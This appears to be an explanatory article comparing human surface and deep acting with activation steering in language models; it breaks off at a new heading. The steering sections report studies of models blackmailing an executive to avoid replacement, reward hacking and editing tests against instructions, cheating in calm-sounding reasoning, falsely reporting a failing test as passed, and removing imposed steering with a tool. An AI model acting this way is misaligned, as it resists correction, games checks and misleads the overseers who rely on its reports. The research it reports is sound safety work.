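# Does steering change a language model's dispositions or only the emotion it displays?

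## Surface acting and deep acting in people

Surface acting and deep acting are two ways of managing emotion when a job or social occasion calls for a feeling that a person does not have. In surface acting, the person changes their face, voice and posture but not the underlying feeling. In deep acting, the person tries to change the feeling itself, and the display follows from it. The American sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild set out the ideas behind the distinction in a 1979 article and developed them in her 1983 book, *The Managed Heart*. Psychologists who study work later tried to measure the distinction, and much of the trouble with it comes from those attempts.

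### Feeling rules and paid smiles

Hochschild began with private life, where people share understandings of what feelings they owe one another, such as sorrow at a funeral or pleasure at a gift. Hochschild called these feeling rules. When the right feeling does not arise, people try to produce it. They may change the thoughts that feed the feeling, slow their breathing to calm the body, or smile in the hope of becoming more cheerful. Although such a smile is an outward movement, Hochschild counted it as work on the feeling because it is meant to change the feeling. An onlooker therefore cannot tell which kind of acting is going on just by watching someone's face.

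In *The Managed Heart*, Hochschild studied this effort in paid work and called it emotional labour, which she defined as managing feeling to create a display that other people can see. Her main cases were flight attendants and bill collectors. Airlines wanted attendants to stay calm and cheerful because passengers were paying for that experience as well as the seat. Collection agencies, by contrast, wanted collectors to stay suspicious of debtors and talk down to them, whether or not the collectors privately sided with the company.

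Hochschild took the idea of deep acting from the theatre. In method acting, which goes back to the Russian director Konstantin Stanislavski, an actor remembers events that once produced the emotion needed for a scene and lets the emotion return. Airline training similarly taught attendants to think of passengers as children, so that they would not get angry at childish behaviour. If this works, the attendant feels little irritation and so has little to hide.

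Later researchers have mostly treated surface acting as the harmful kind. But according to Scambler, in *Sociological Theorists*, deep acting troubled Hochschild most, because it puts the means of producing a worker's feelings at the service of the job. A burnout questionnaire would not necessarily detect this effect.

### Before the emotion forms, or after

Hochschild described the two kinds of acting but didn't give much of a mechanism for either. The psychologist Alicia Grandey supplied one in *Emotion Regulation in the Workplace* (2000), using a model from James Gross, who ran laboratory studies of how people control their emotions.

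*Antecedent- and Response-Focused Emotion Regulation* (Gross, 1998) treats an emotion as a sequence. A person meets a cue and evaluates it, and the evaluation triggers tendencies to respond in behaviour, felt experience and the body. The person can still adjust those tendencies before anything shows. Antecedent-focused regulation changes the input to this sequence, as when a person avoids the situation, alters it, turns attention elsewhere or reinterprets it. Response-focused regulation changes the output once the emotion is under way, as when the person holds it back, intensifies it or cuts it short. Gross and John (2003) give an everyday example of each. An applicant can use reappraisal to feel less threatened by an admissions interview, by treating it as a chance to find out whether she likes the school. A card player who keeps a poker face while holding a great hand is using expressive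 suppression.

Grandey proposed that deep acting regulates the input and surface acting regulates the output. Service workers rarely get to choose their customers, so they regulate the input mostly by directing their attention or reinterpreting the situation. Grandey knew an aspiring opera singer who whistled arias while serving in a coffeehouse, because doing something she loved put her in the mood the job required. The two theories fit together well, but not perfectly. Grandey listed exercise and drugs among the response-focused methods, though they change a person's state as well as the display.

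Blake Ashforth and Ronald Humphrey pointed out in 1993 that some workers feel the emotions they show and so are not acting. They defined emotional labour by visible behaviour, so their definition could include genuine displays that take no effort. James Diefendorff and colleagues, among others, later treated this naturally felt expression as a separate category from surface and deep acting.

Suppose a passenger whose flight has been cancelled shouts at the airline's rebooking clerk that the staff are useless, and she gets angry. If she surface acts, she lowers her voice, smiles and finds him a seat, but stays just as angry. If she deep acts, she tells herself that he is frightened of missing his daughter's wedding, or remembers a night she spent stranded in an airport. Her anger eases, and she speaks gently without trying. The clerk at the next window, who has always sympathized with stranded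 travellers, feels sorry for the man straight away and doesn't need to manage his own feelings.

The passenger might see the same thing in all three cases. But suppose the clerk is free to waive the rebooking fee and the passenger has not asked. Grandey describes anger as carrying an urge to attack, which regulation overrides so that people behave acceptably. A clerk who surface acts still has the urge but is suppressing it, so the theory would predict that she waives the fee less often than a clerk whose anger has gone. Researchers in this field have much less evidence on choices of this kind, because they usually collect data on burnout, job attitudes and customer satisfaction.

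### Telling them apart

The easiest way to measure surface and deep acting is a questionnaire in which workers rate how often they put on a mask and how often they try to feel the emotions they have to show. Researchers can also have observers rate the displayed emotion, look for involuntary signs of what the worker feels, take physiological measurements, or track who later burns out. Involuntary signs are a weak guide. Grandey cites research on deception in which people who held back their expressions gave only slight signs of doing so.

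Gross's 1998 experiment combined several of these measures and is still the clearest demonstration that display, feeling and bodily response can change separately. In it, 120 students watched a 64-second close-up of an arm amputation. A third of them just watched. Gross told another third to view the film in a detached, technical way, so that they would feel nothing, and the rest to behave so that nobody watching could tell they felt anything. A hidden camera filmed the students, and four raters who did not know the instructions scored the recordings. The figures below are changes from each student's baseline.

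| Change during the film | Watching | Reappraising | Suppressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust that raters saw | 2.30 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Disgust that students reported | (comparison group) | lower than watching | no reliable difference from watching |
| Finger pulse amplitude (a bigger drop means more arousal) | −3.25 | −2.70 | −6.08 |
| Skin conductance (a bigger rise means more arousal) | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.79 |

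The students in the suppression group had the calmest faces. But they reported as much disgust as the students who just watched, and their bodies were more aroused, so ranking the groups by their faces alone would have put them in almost the reverse order.

The result for reappraisal is less clear. The students who reappraised showed less disgust and said they felt less than those who just watched, but the two groups' bodily responses were indistinguishable. The self-reports suggest that reappraisal changed the emotion, but some students may have reported feeling less because they had just been told not to feel anything. The lower ratings from observers do not settle the question, since suppression lowered those too. Three students who just watched and four who suppressed asked to stop the film, while nobody in the reappraisal group did. This evidence comes from behavior rather than self-report,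 but with numbers this small the difference could be chance.

In *Hiding feelings* (1997), Gross and Robert Levenson had 180 people watch neutral, sad and amusing films, while half of them hid their reactions. Hiding made no bodily difference during the neutral film but raised cardiovascular arousal during the other two, which suggests that the strain comes from holding an emotion in and not merely from keeping still. The people who hid their reactions also reported less amusement, so suppression apparently changed the feeling itself, which it is supposed to leave alone.

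Bodily measures seem to be a limited guide to whether a person has changed an emotion or only its display. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* (Zaehringer, Jennen-Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis of 78 studies, found that the effects of suppression and reappraisal on heart, skin and similar measures were small on average and highly inconsistent. For example, skin conductance under suppression was 0.85 standard deviations higher than in the comparison group in one sample and 0.72 lower in another. Two other measures, activity in the frowning muscle and the startle blink, showed medium-sized effects that were consistent across studies. However, the frowning muscle is part of the display, so it cannot show on its own whether the underlying emotion has changed. Zaehringer and colleagues also found that some experimenters had used the label "suppression"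 for instructions that were really reappraisal, which probably made the results less clear.

These experiments also differ from work at the rebooking desk because a student who suppresses disgust only has to show no emotion, while the clerk has to hide anger and show warmth at the same time. The clerk also does this all day, for pay. Grandey raised this in 2000 as a limit on what the laboratory work could establish.

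### What each strategy costs

The evidence from workplaces is mainly correlational. Ute Hülsheger and Anna Schewe pooled 494 correlations from 95 studies in *On the costs and benefits of emotional labor* (2011). Surface acting and a related measure, the felt mismatch between one's emotions and those the job requires, both correlated with signs of poor well-being at between .39 and .48. Each therefore shares roughly 15 to 23 per cent of its variation with those signs. Correlations with job attitudes were between −.24 and −.40, and those with performance were much weaker, between −.05 and −.20. Deep acting had only weak links to well-being and job attitudes, but it was associated with somewhat better emotional performance (.18) and more satisfied customers (.37).

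One explanation is that the harm comes from a mismatch between felt and displayed emotion. In *Moving emotional labor beyond surface and deep acting*, Jessica Mesmer-Magnus, Leslie DeChurch and Amy Wax regrouped 109 studies, covering 36,619 people, by whether the two matched. Mismatch was associated with harm to health, attitudes and performance, while matching emotions were not associated with the same harm. On this view, a clerk who talks herself into sympathy should fare about as well as a colleague who felt it from the start, because both feel what they show.

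Smaller studies give some reason to distinguish deep acting from genuine expression. *Investigating the relationship between emotional labor levels, job satisfaction, and burnout* surveyed nursing academics and found that genuine expression was associated with less burnout, surface acting was associated with more, and deep acting was unrelated to burnout. If burnout depended only on whether feeling and display agree, deep acting should have shown a result closer to that of genuine expression.

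All of this evidence relies heavily on self-report. Typically the same worker rates how much she fakes and how exhausted she is on the same form, so a bad week could raise both ratings. The direction of causation is also uncertain. *Emotional Labor and Burnout among Teachers*, a systematic review, includes a study in which teachers turned to surface acting after they began to feel exhausted. That pattern would produce a correlation between faking and burnout even if faking did no harm.

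People also mix the two strategies. In *Emotion regulation resource profiles among employees*, a survey of 1,552 workers, surface and deep acting correlated at .14, so workers who did more of one did, if anything, slightly more of the other. As usual, though, only surface acting was associated with worse health, correlating at .28 with depression and .25 with insomnia, compared with −.08 and −.06 for deep acting. Gross's students also mixed the strategies, even though an experimenter told them which to use. Afterwards, they were asked whether they had tried not to feel anything and whether they had felt emotions but hidden them. On each question, the two regulating groups differed from each other far less than the group whose instruction matched the question differed from the students who just watched. A score for "surface acting" is probably best read as a matter of degree.

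Researchers disagree about whether deep acting is the better strategy. One would expect it to take effort, and some researchers find that it does. *A study on the structural relationship between emotional labor, job burnout*, a study of Korean office workers, cites research in which deep actors spent more emotional energy and surface actors protected themselves from exhaustion. Studies that collect people's reports close to the event suggest the opposite. *Emotional labor as emotion regulation investigated with ecological momentary assessment* covers one in which surface acting raised the effort people reported for a given encounter and deep acting did not. These reports deserve more weight on this point because they depend less on memory, though they are still self-reports.

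Gross raised a different risk that a burnout scale is poorly suited to measure. Negative emotions prompt people to act, and a person who reinterprets a situation too thoroughly may stop noticing what is wrong with it. His examples were hazards at work and an abusive partner. Someone who talks herself out of her fear may stay, even though she would still have a reason to leave if she had only hidden it.

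## What steering does inside a model, and how the acting distinction carries over

A psychologist has to ask the clerk at the rebooking desk whether she is still angry, or look for signs in her body. Researchers have better access to a language model if they run it themselves. They can record the numbers it computes as it writes, change some of them, and see what it writes instead. Activation steering makes this kind of change. Whether it resembles surface acting or deep acting depends on what happens to those numbers afterward.

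### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes by predicting one token at a time. It turns each token into a list of numbers, then updates that list in a series of steps called layers. The list at a given layer is the token's activation. In GPT-2 XL, a small older model from OpenAI, each activation holds 1,600 numbers.

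Each layer computes two updates. The attention update brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the activation for "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. The feed-forward update works on each token separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as a sum:

new activation = old activation + attention update + feed-forward update

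Researchers call this running sum the residual stream because each layer adds to its input rather than replacing it, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains. At any depth, the stream equals the starting list plus every update so far. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), one layer can pass information to another only through this stream. After the last layer, the model rescales the sum and converts it into a probability for each possible next token.

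If someone adds their own list of numbers to the stream partway through, it stays in the sum, and every later layer works from the altered total.

### Making and adding a steering vector

Suppose a researcher wants a calmer model. She runs the model on text that shows calm and on text that doesn't, records the activations at one layer, and averages each set. The steering vector v is the difference:

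v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it)

Later, while the model works on some other text, she adds a multiple of v to the activation h at that layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes away from calm.

Suppose an activation had only three numbers. Two calm passages give (3, 1, 4) and (5, 1, 2), which average to (4, 1, 3). Two agitated passages give (1, 2, 2) and (3, 4, 4), which average to (2, 3, 3). Subtracting the agitated average from the calm one gives v = (2, −2, 0). The third entry is 0 because the third number had the same average in both sets, even though it varied between passages. If the model's activation is (1, 4, 5) while it answers an angry passenger, steering with α = 0.5 adds (1, −1, 0), which gives (2, 3, 5).

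The subtraction isolates calm only if the two sets of text differ in nothing else. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, tried to meet this condition in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, and the researchers averaged the activations from the fiftieth token of each story onwards. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions, so the text "without the trait" here expresses other emotions rather than none. Things unrelated to emotion still sometimes affected the resulting vectors, so the researchers reduced this effect by removing the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text. In their paper, a steering strength of 0.05 means adding a vector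 one-twentieth the usual length of an activation.

A much cruder vector, made from a single pair of prompts, can also work. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result while a model continued the words "I hate you because". The unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." A vector for weddings, added at the best layer, raised the share of continuations with wedding-related words from about 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent. It barely changed the model's answers to general-knowledge questions.

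Turner and colleagues speculate that steering changes the model's "currently active mixture of goals and priorities". Their experiments don't establish this, because they measured the topic, sentiment and toxicity of the text, and a model can write about weddings at length without any change in its goals.

### How prompting and fine-tuning differ

Prompting and fine-tuning are more familiar ways than steering to make a model calmer. A user can ask for calm in the prompt, or a developer can train the model further, for example on calm answers. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) pictures a model's possible behaviours as a landscape, where fine-tuning reshapes the land, prompting changes the starting point, and steering deflects the path.

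Fine-tuning changes the weights, the stored numbers that determine what update each layer computes for any text. A prompt changes the text but not the weights. Steering changes the activations directly, without changing the weights or the text.

A disposition is a tendency to choose in a certain way across many situations. Fine-tuning can change a disposition lastingly, and developers find the change hard to undo. A steered model returns to its old behaviour as soon as the researcher stops adding the vector, so steering changes a disposition at most temporarily. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to test whether the model chooses differently across many situations while they add the vector.

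Steering also seems to depend on what the model has already learned. Turner and colleagues doubt that it could teach a new skill. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering a Llama model towards personality traits gave an average trait score of 90.8, slightly above the 87.9 from prompting. For imitating public figures, steering scored only 51.4, against 89.1 for prompting. The paper attributes the difference to the kind of behaviour being steered. It argues that personality traits are internal dispositions that a vector can easily push, while imitation needs knowledge that the vector doesn't supply. That may be right about the public figures, but a high trait score doesn't show whether steering changed the model's choices or only its manner.

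Prompting and steering are more alike than the landscape picture suggests, because a prompt also works by changing activations. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) points out that both can alter the activations of early tokens, which later tokens draw on through attention. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) goes further and treats a prompt as a kind of activation steering whose strength varies from token to token.

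### What the edit has to reach

Surface acting changes the outside, while deep acting changes the inside. Steering changes a model's activations, but that isn't enough to make it deep acting. An instruction to end every reply with a smiley face also changes activations, so it would count as deep acting by the same standard.

Steering changes more than a model's displayed emotion if it affects the computations that determine the model's choices, and not only those that determine its tone and what it writes about itself. Finding an internal change isn't enough to show this, because activation steering always causes one. Everything a model writes, including the most superficial features of its tone, comes out of the residual stream.

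The three-number example shows how steering can change a model's tone without changing its decision. Suppose the tone of the reply depends on the first number minus the second, and the decision to waive the passenger's rebooking fee depends on the third. Steering moved the activation from (1, 4, 5) to (2, 3, 5). The tone score rises from −3 to −1 while the waiver score stays at 5, so the model sounds calmer but charges the same fee. If the waiver depended on the sum of the first and third numbers instead, its score would rise from 6 to 7, and the same edit might change the decision.

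More generally, suppose a later computation takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, with weights r. Steering changes that sum by α(r · v), where r · v is found by multiplying the matching entries of r and v and adding the products. When r · v is zero, steering doesn't change the sum, however large α is.

Real layers do more than take weighted sums, so an edit can have effects that this formula misses. The running sum helps to separate them. If a researcher adds αv at one layer, then after the last layer the activation for that token is:

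unsteered final activation + αv + changes in the later layers' updates

The αv term passes directly to the output, where it can make some words more likely even if no later layer responds to it. Sofroniew and colleagues calculated this direct effect for their emotion vectors and found that the "desperate" vector made tokens such as "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely. A steered model might therefore use more desperate language while the rest of its computation stays much the same.

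Any wider effect has to come through the later layers, so it matters where the researcher adds the vector. Adding it after the last layer would leave only the direct effect. Turner and colleagues got the best results from layers around the middle. Sofroniew and colleagues found that early layers mostly encode the emotional tone of the current words, while later ones encode the emotion relevant to what the model is about to write. They took most of their measurements about two-thirds of the way through the model.

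Models make their choices in words, so the direct effect of steering can change those choices as well as the emotion displayed, and a changed choice may not come from the later layers. In *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) steered models along two axes, how pleasant an emotion is and how intense it is. This also changed how often the models refused requests and how sycophantic they were, meaning how readily they told users what they wanted to hear. Sun and colleagues attribute these changes to shifted word probabilities. If refusals usually open with an apology, for example, making apologetic words less likely could make refusals rarer, even if the model's assessment of the request stayed the same. The model's behavior would still have changed, but the change might disappear if the model had to answer with a single letter, so it is weak evidence of a changed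 disposition.

Ostermann and colleagues likewise warn that a change in behaviour does not show that a researcher has captured the reasoning behind it. Their definition of adaptation covers any systematic method that reliably changes behaviour to meet new requirements. A vector that only softens a model's tone would therefore count as adaptation, as would one that changes its decisions.

### Four possible outcomes

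Suppose an airline uses a language model to handle rebookings and lets it waive the fee. A researcher steers the model towards sympathy and compares it with the unsteered model on the same cases. A waived fee counts as choice, while a statement such as "I feel for you" counts as display, because display here includes the model's self-reports.

| What moves | What the researcher sees | Nearest human case |
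|---|---|---|
| Display and choice | Kinder replies, and more waived fees | Deep acting |
| Display only | Kinder replies, and as many waived fees as before | Surface acting |
| Choice only | Replies in the same tone as before, but more waived fees | No neat counterpart |
| Neither | No difference | An attempt at acting that failed |

When steering changes both the emotion a model displays and the choices it makes, it only partly resembles deep acting. A steering vector could soften the model's tone and increase the number of waivers independently, and the counts would be the same as if one change had caused the other.

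The human scheme doesn't cover a change in choices without a change in display, because it starts with a display that the job demands and treats both kinds of acting as ways of producing it. Airline staff don't work on their feelings in order to look the same as before. A card player with a poker face comes closest, but he is hiding a feeling he didn't deliberately produce. In models, steering can change choices without changing the emotion displayed. When Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation, it cheated more often on impossible coding tasks, in some cases with no sign of emotion in the text.

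If neither the display nor the choices change, the push may have been too weak or in the wrong place. Turner and colleagues chose the strength and layer by trial and error, and they report some vectors that failed. If only the display changes, a stronger push might have changed the choices too. But researchers can't keep raising α, because steering also made the text less fluent. A result therefore applies only to the vector, layer and strength tested, and it will usually fall between the rows. For example, a vector might make nearly every reply kinder but add only a handful of waivers.

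### Where the analogy fails

A clerk who deep acts chooses to think of the shouting passenger as frightened, and she could choose otherwise. With steering, someone else adds the vector, which is more like secretly giving the clerk a sedative than like deep acting. Prompting is closer to deep acting, because a model told to stay calm is in roughly the position of Gross's students, who were told how to handle their disgust.

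Much of the research on workers is about how acting strains them, but nobody has shown that steering makes a model work harder. Adding a vector takes the same arithmetic whether it softens the model's tone or changes its decision. The findings on burnout therefore give no reason to expect that a mismatch between a model's display and whatever lies behind it would harm the model.

The biggest gap concerns feeling. Surface acting needs a feeling to hide, and nobody has established that a language model feels anything. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the company's research for general readers, says outright that the results do not settle this. Sofroniew and colleagues add several differences from human emotion:

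- A model has no body, so it has no racing heart or hormones.
- The same emotion vectors apply to the assistant, the user and any character in a story.
- The vectors follow whichever emotion matters for the text at hand and do not hold a mood across the conversation.

They acknowledge that their methods may have missed a lasting state. A model also might not need one, since attention lets it look up earlier parts of the conversation when they become relevant.

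To apply the acting distinction to a model, we need something measurable in place of human feeling. The obvious candidates are the model's choices across many situations and the representations that drive them.

Anthropic's summary still compares the model to a method actor, who has to get inside a character's head to play the part well. Hochschild took the idea of deep acting from the same tradition. Developers train a model to play an assistant, and in Anthropic's account, the model's representations of the assistant's emotions affect what the assistant does, much as an actor's beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

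The full paper, published on the same day, instead compares the model to an author writing about a character in a novel. Method actors call up the emotion in themselves, while a novelist in a good mood can write a furious character. The novelist seems the better match for a system that uses the same emotion vectors for every character. A novelist can also write a clerk who fakes a smile, which requires keeping track of both the smile and the anger behind it. Sofroniew and colleagues found a representation of roughly this situation, in which a character stays outwardly calm when one would expect anger. So a model might represent its own assistant character as surface acting, even without steering.

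### Choosing for a fictional character

One study does apply the acting categories to language models, though not to steering. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, gave five models 500 short scenarios in which someone feels an emotion in front of another person. In one, a person is afraid of bullies at work while a newer colleague looks on. The model had to choose how the person responds:

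- **Surface acting:** the person gives a short laugh, but their hands shake against the desk.
- **Deep acting:** the person reflects that the bullies' words are about their own problems, breathes more slowly and answers evenly.
- **Genuine expression:** the person tells the bullies to stop, in a breaking voice.

The models answered as 50 film and television characters. Saim and Jiang described each character in two ways, through ratings from the public and through a personality questionnaire that the model had filled in as the character. Deep acting was the most common choice in eight of the ten combinations of model and description, and its share ranged from about 39 to 61 per cent.

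The preference for deep acting was stronger without a character. On 50 of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 with no persona picked deep acting 68 per cent of the time and surface acting 10 per cent. When it was given only a character's name and the title of the work, the figures were about 37 and 30 per cent. Saim and Jiang suggest that the models learned from their training text to treat deep acting as the proper response and surface acting as slightly disreputable. The wording of the options may also have contributed. The instructions required every surface-acting option to include one involuntary sign of the person's real feeling, so surface acting was always presented as flawed, while deep acting was presented as successful.

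None of this is evidence about what goes on inside the models. The prompt asked which option the character would most naturally choose, and the model replied with a single letter. It had no emotional display to manage, and nobody measured its activations. GPT-5.4 chose deep acting 98 per cent of the time as Tuvok, the self-controlled Vulcan in *Star Trek: Voyager*, and 37 per cent of the time as Gaius Baltar in *Battlestar Galactica*. The model's weights were the same in both cases, and only the character description changed. A television critic could give similar answers about Tuvok without managing any emotion.

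Saim and Jiang call their findings correlational and leave the mechanism to future work. No study appears to have sorted the effects of steering into surface and deep acting, so anyone who applies these terms to steering is borrowing them from research on workers. They also have to decide which of the four outcomes each steering experiment shows, usually from measurements taken for another purpose.

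## The view that steering reaches what drives choices

On the strongest view of steering, a model uses the same internal representations to choose its words and its actions, so steering with a vector for calm or desperation should change its decisions as well as its tone. Anthropic gives a reason to expect this, based on how models learn. A model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and a character who feels guilty makes different choices from one who feels vindicated. Representing guilt therefore helps the model predict what a character will do as well as say. Developers later train the model to play an assistant, but they can't specify how it should behave in every situation. In situations they didn't cover, it may rely on what it learned about people.

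If this view is right, steering should change what a model does in a way that fits the emotion, and by more than steering with a random vector of the same size would. The change should also persist when nothing in the text sounds emotional.

### Emotion vectors and stated preferences

Much of the recent evidence builds on Anthropic's April 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers extracted 171 emotion vectors and checked whether the vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one check, a user said they had taken a dose of Tylenol and asked for advice. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model replied, and the "calm" vector became less active. The prompts differed only in the dose, so the vectors were responding to what the dose meant.

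To test preferences, the researchers listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and had the model choose between pairs of them. The model tended to choose activities that activated the vectors for pleasant emotions. This correlation doesn't show that the vectors influence the choice, since fraud could activate unpleasant emotions while the model rejects it for other reasons. So the researchers added an emotion vector while the model read one of the options, and pleasant emotions made it more likely to pick that option. The vectors therefore affect the model's answers. But the model never had to carry out the activity it picked. Anthropic calls these preferences self-reported, and a model's stated preferences could change without its behavior changing.

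The emotion vectors are not unique to Claude. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, extracted vectors for the same 171 emotions from Gemma-2-27B, a Google model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The direction separating pleasant from unpleasant emotions correlated with human ratings at .72, compared with .81 in Claude. This fits Anthropic's account of where the representations come from. However, Hollowell found much of the same structure in the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the model's first layer processes them, so some of it may reflect little more than which words have similar meanings.

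### Blackmail and impossible coding tasks

Anthropic's two case studies come closer to measuring conduct. In the first, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from company emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22 per cent of the time across a set of similar scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The released model rarely blackmails anyone, so the case study shows what could change an unfinished model's behaviour, not how Claude usually behaves.

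The "desperate" vector also became active without steering. It was active first on other people's desperate emails, as expected of a vector that applies to any character. Its activity then rose as the model wrote its own response, and spiked while the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail. The activity returned to normal once the model went back to sending ordinary emails.

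Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its own leverage. The blackmail rate falls at high strength even though the model is behaving no better, so a count of blackmail attempts would miss the change in behaviour. That change is hard to explain as a matter of tone, since the model adopted a different plan, one that suits an angry person better than a calculating one. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) also found, in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, that effects on behaviour don't simply grow with the strength of the emotion. They tested reasoning, safety and multi-step tasks on the open model Qwen3-8B.

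Unpleasant emotions didn't always make the model behave worse. Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, and Anthropic suggests this removed the model's hesitation.

The second case study used coding tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one, it had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then submitted a shortcut that relied on a mathematical property shared by all the test lists, which passed the tests but would fail on other lists. Researchers call this reward hacking. Across a set of these tasks, steering towards desperation increased reward hacking and steering towards calm reduced it.

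In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-27B, with a random-direction control. They gave the model a software repair task with contradictory tests, told it not to change the tests, and counted a run as cheating if it changed them anyway. The table shows the results of subtracting different vectors, all at the same strength.

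| Vector subtracted | Runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random direction | no change |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| "Task going badly" | 39% |

On a second task, where the unsteered model cheated 41 per cent of the time, adding desperation raised the rate to 83 per cent. These results measure what the model did to the test files, so no judge had to rate its tone. The comparison with a random direction matters because a model that cheats in nearly every run might cheat less after any disturbance. The nostalgia result suggests that steering towards or away from an unrelated emotion can have some effect, but desperation had more than twice as much. The vector for a task going badly had the largest effect of these, which gives some support to the rival view that emotion vectors work because they overlap with the model's representation of its situation.

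Stronger steering can make these results misleading. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues doubled the strength of the "task going badly" vector, the cheating stopped, but in 13 of 20 runs the model kept reporting that a failing test had passed. It may have stopped cheating because it no longer detected the failure. Even the weaker steering was about ten times as large as the rise the researchers measured before the model cheated without steering, so natural changes along the vector probably explain only part of the unsteered cheating.

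The effect was also absent in one setting, where Gemma-4-31B could pass a business task by copying a competitor's file. Steering with the desperation or "task going badly" vector did not change how often the model opened the file. The instructions were ambiguous about whether this was allowed, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the vectors only matter when the model knows it is cheating.

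### Cheating in a composed voice

Anthropic found that two ways of steering increased cheating by about the same amount but affected the text differently. When the researchers steered Claude away from calm, its reasoning was full of outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." It also included a question about whether it was supposed to cheat, and celebration when the tests passed. When they steered it towards desperation, the reasoning in some cases showed no emotion and read as methodical.

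Steering away from calm changed both display and choice. Steering towards desperation changed both when the desperation showed, and only choice when it didn't. Anthropic says that the desperation didn't show "in some cases". Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, makes the stronger claim that the output under desperation steering showed no visible signs of desperation.

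When the researchers steered Claude's internal representation of desperation, Claude cheated while its manner stayed calm. This looks a little like surface acting, but a surface actor works to produce the calm manner, and nobody had asked Claude to hide anything.

This result is important because steering might change choices only through the words the model writes. A vector can directly make emotional words more likely, as the "desperate" vector does, and the model may then act in keeping with what it has just written. A model trained to predict text might follow a page of panicked reasoning with something rash, as a human reader would expect. That could explain the cheating that came with outbursts, but not any extra cheating in text with no emotional words.

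The examples alone don't show that steering increased this kind of cheating. Claude sometimes cheats on these tasks without steering, so a composed run might have ended in cheating anyway. Researchers would need to compare how often composed cheating occurs with and without steering. Text can also create pressure to cheat without obviously emotional words. If the model writes that there is no other way to pass the tests, it sounds composed, but that statement is still a reason to cheat. A better test would keep the text the same and change only what happens inside the model.

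### The same words with different choices

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, ran this test. Valence means how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and their steering vector ran from states such as distress and dread to states such as contentment and serenity. They told a model that it was visiting two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. The model visited each zone six times and wrote a few sentences about its experience on each visit. They steered it during its visits to one zone but not the other, then switched the steering off and asked which zone it would like to continue in.

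The model favoured the zone where it had received pleasant steering, but the steering had also made its descriptions of that zone more pleasant. Steering could also have influenced the choice through the KV cache, where a model stores intermediate results for every token and uses them, through attention, to process later tokens. To separate the two effects, Berg and Kaiser had the model process the same transcript again without steering, which kept the words but removed any trace of steering from the cache. The model still leaned towards the pleasant zone, so the words alone had an effect. It leaned more strongly with the original cache, so the trace of steering in the cache had an effect as well.

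In a second version, the model wrote all its descriptions without steering. Berg and Kaiser then steered it only while it reread the passages about one zone, so the text was identical whether they applied pleasant steering, unpleasant steering or none. The model's preference still followed the steering, and stronger steering moved it further. This happened in five of the seven open models they tested. Steering in random directions had much smaller effects that averaged around zero.

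The vector might just have made the model more likely to write the steered zone's name. To check, the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, and the effect reversed in every model that had shown it. The other two models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, gave weaker results. When the researchers combined the two questions, the valence vector had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions in all seven models, but in Qwen3-32B that result came entirely from the question about avoiding.

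This is the best evidence that steering can change a choice without changing the display, because the design kept the display fixed. But the choice was artificial, between two labels with nothing at stake. It's also unclear whose state the steering changed. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the transcripts so that a person called Maya visited the zones, and steered the model while it read about her visits. In the three models they tested, this shifted the model's own choice about as much as steering it during its own visits had. The model seems to have learned that one zone was good and the other bad, and nothing suggests that its mood improved.

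Berg and Kaiser also tested saved versions of OLMo-2-32B from different stages of training to see when the link between valence and choice appears. The valence vector was almost the same across these versions. In the earliest, trained only to predict text, it had little effect on the choice of zone. The effect was still small after fine-tuning on example answers and emerged mainly during preference training. So a model can represent an emotion well, as Gemma-2-27B did in Hollowell's study, before the representation has much influence on its choices. Anthropic's argument from text prediction may explain where the representations come from, but in this model most of the link to choice came later.

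In a final experiment, the researchers gave OLMo a tool that removed the steering, without telling it what the steering did. It used the tool on about 35 per cent of turns under the strongest unpleasant steering, compared with 4 to 5 per cent under pleasant steering and about 7 per cent under random directions. In one conversation, it said that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences, and used the tool in the same turn. It rarely used a second tool to give itself pleasant steering, and did so not significantly more often than it did without imposed steering.

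### Generosity in games

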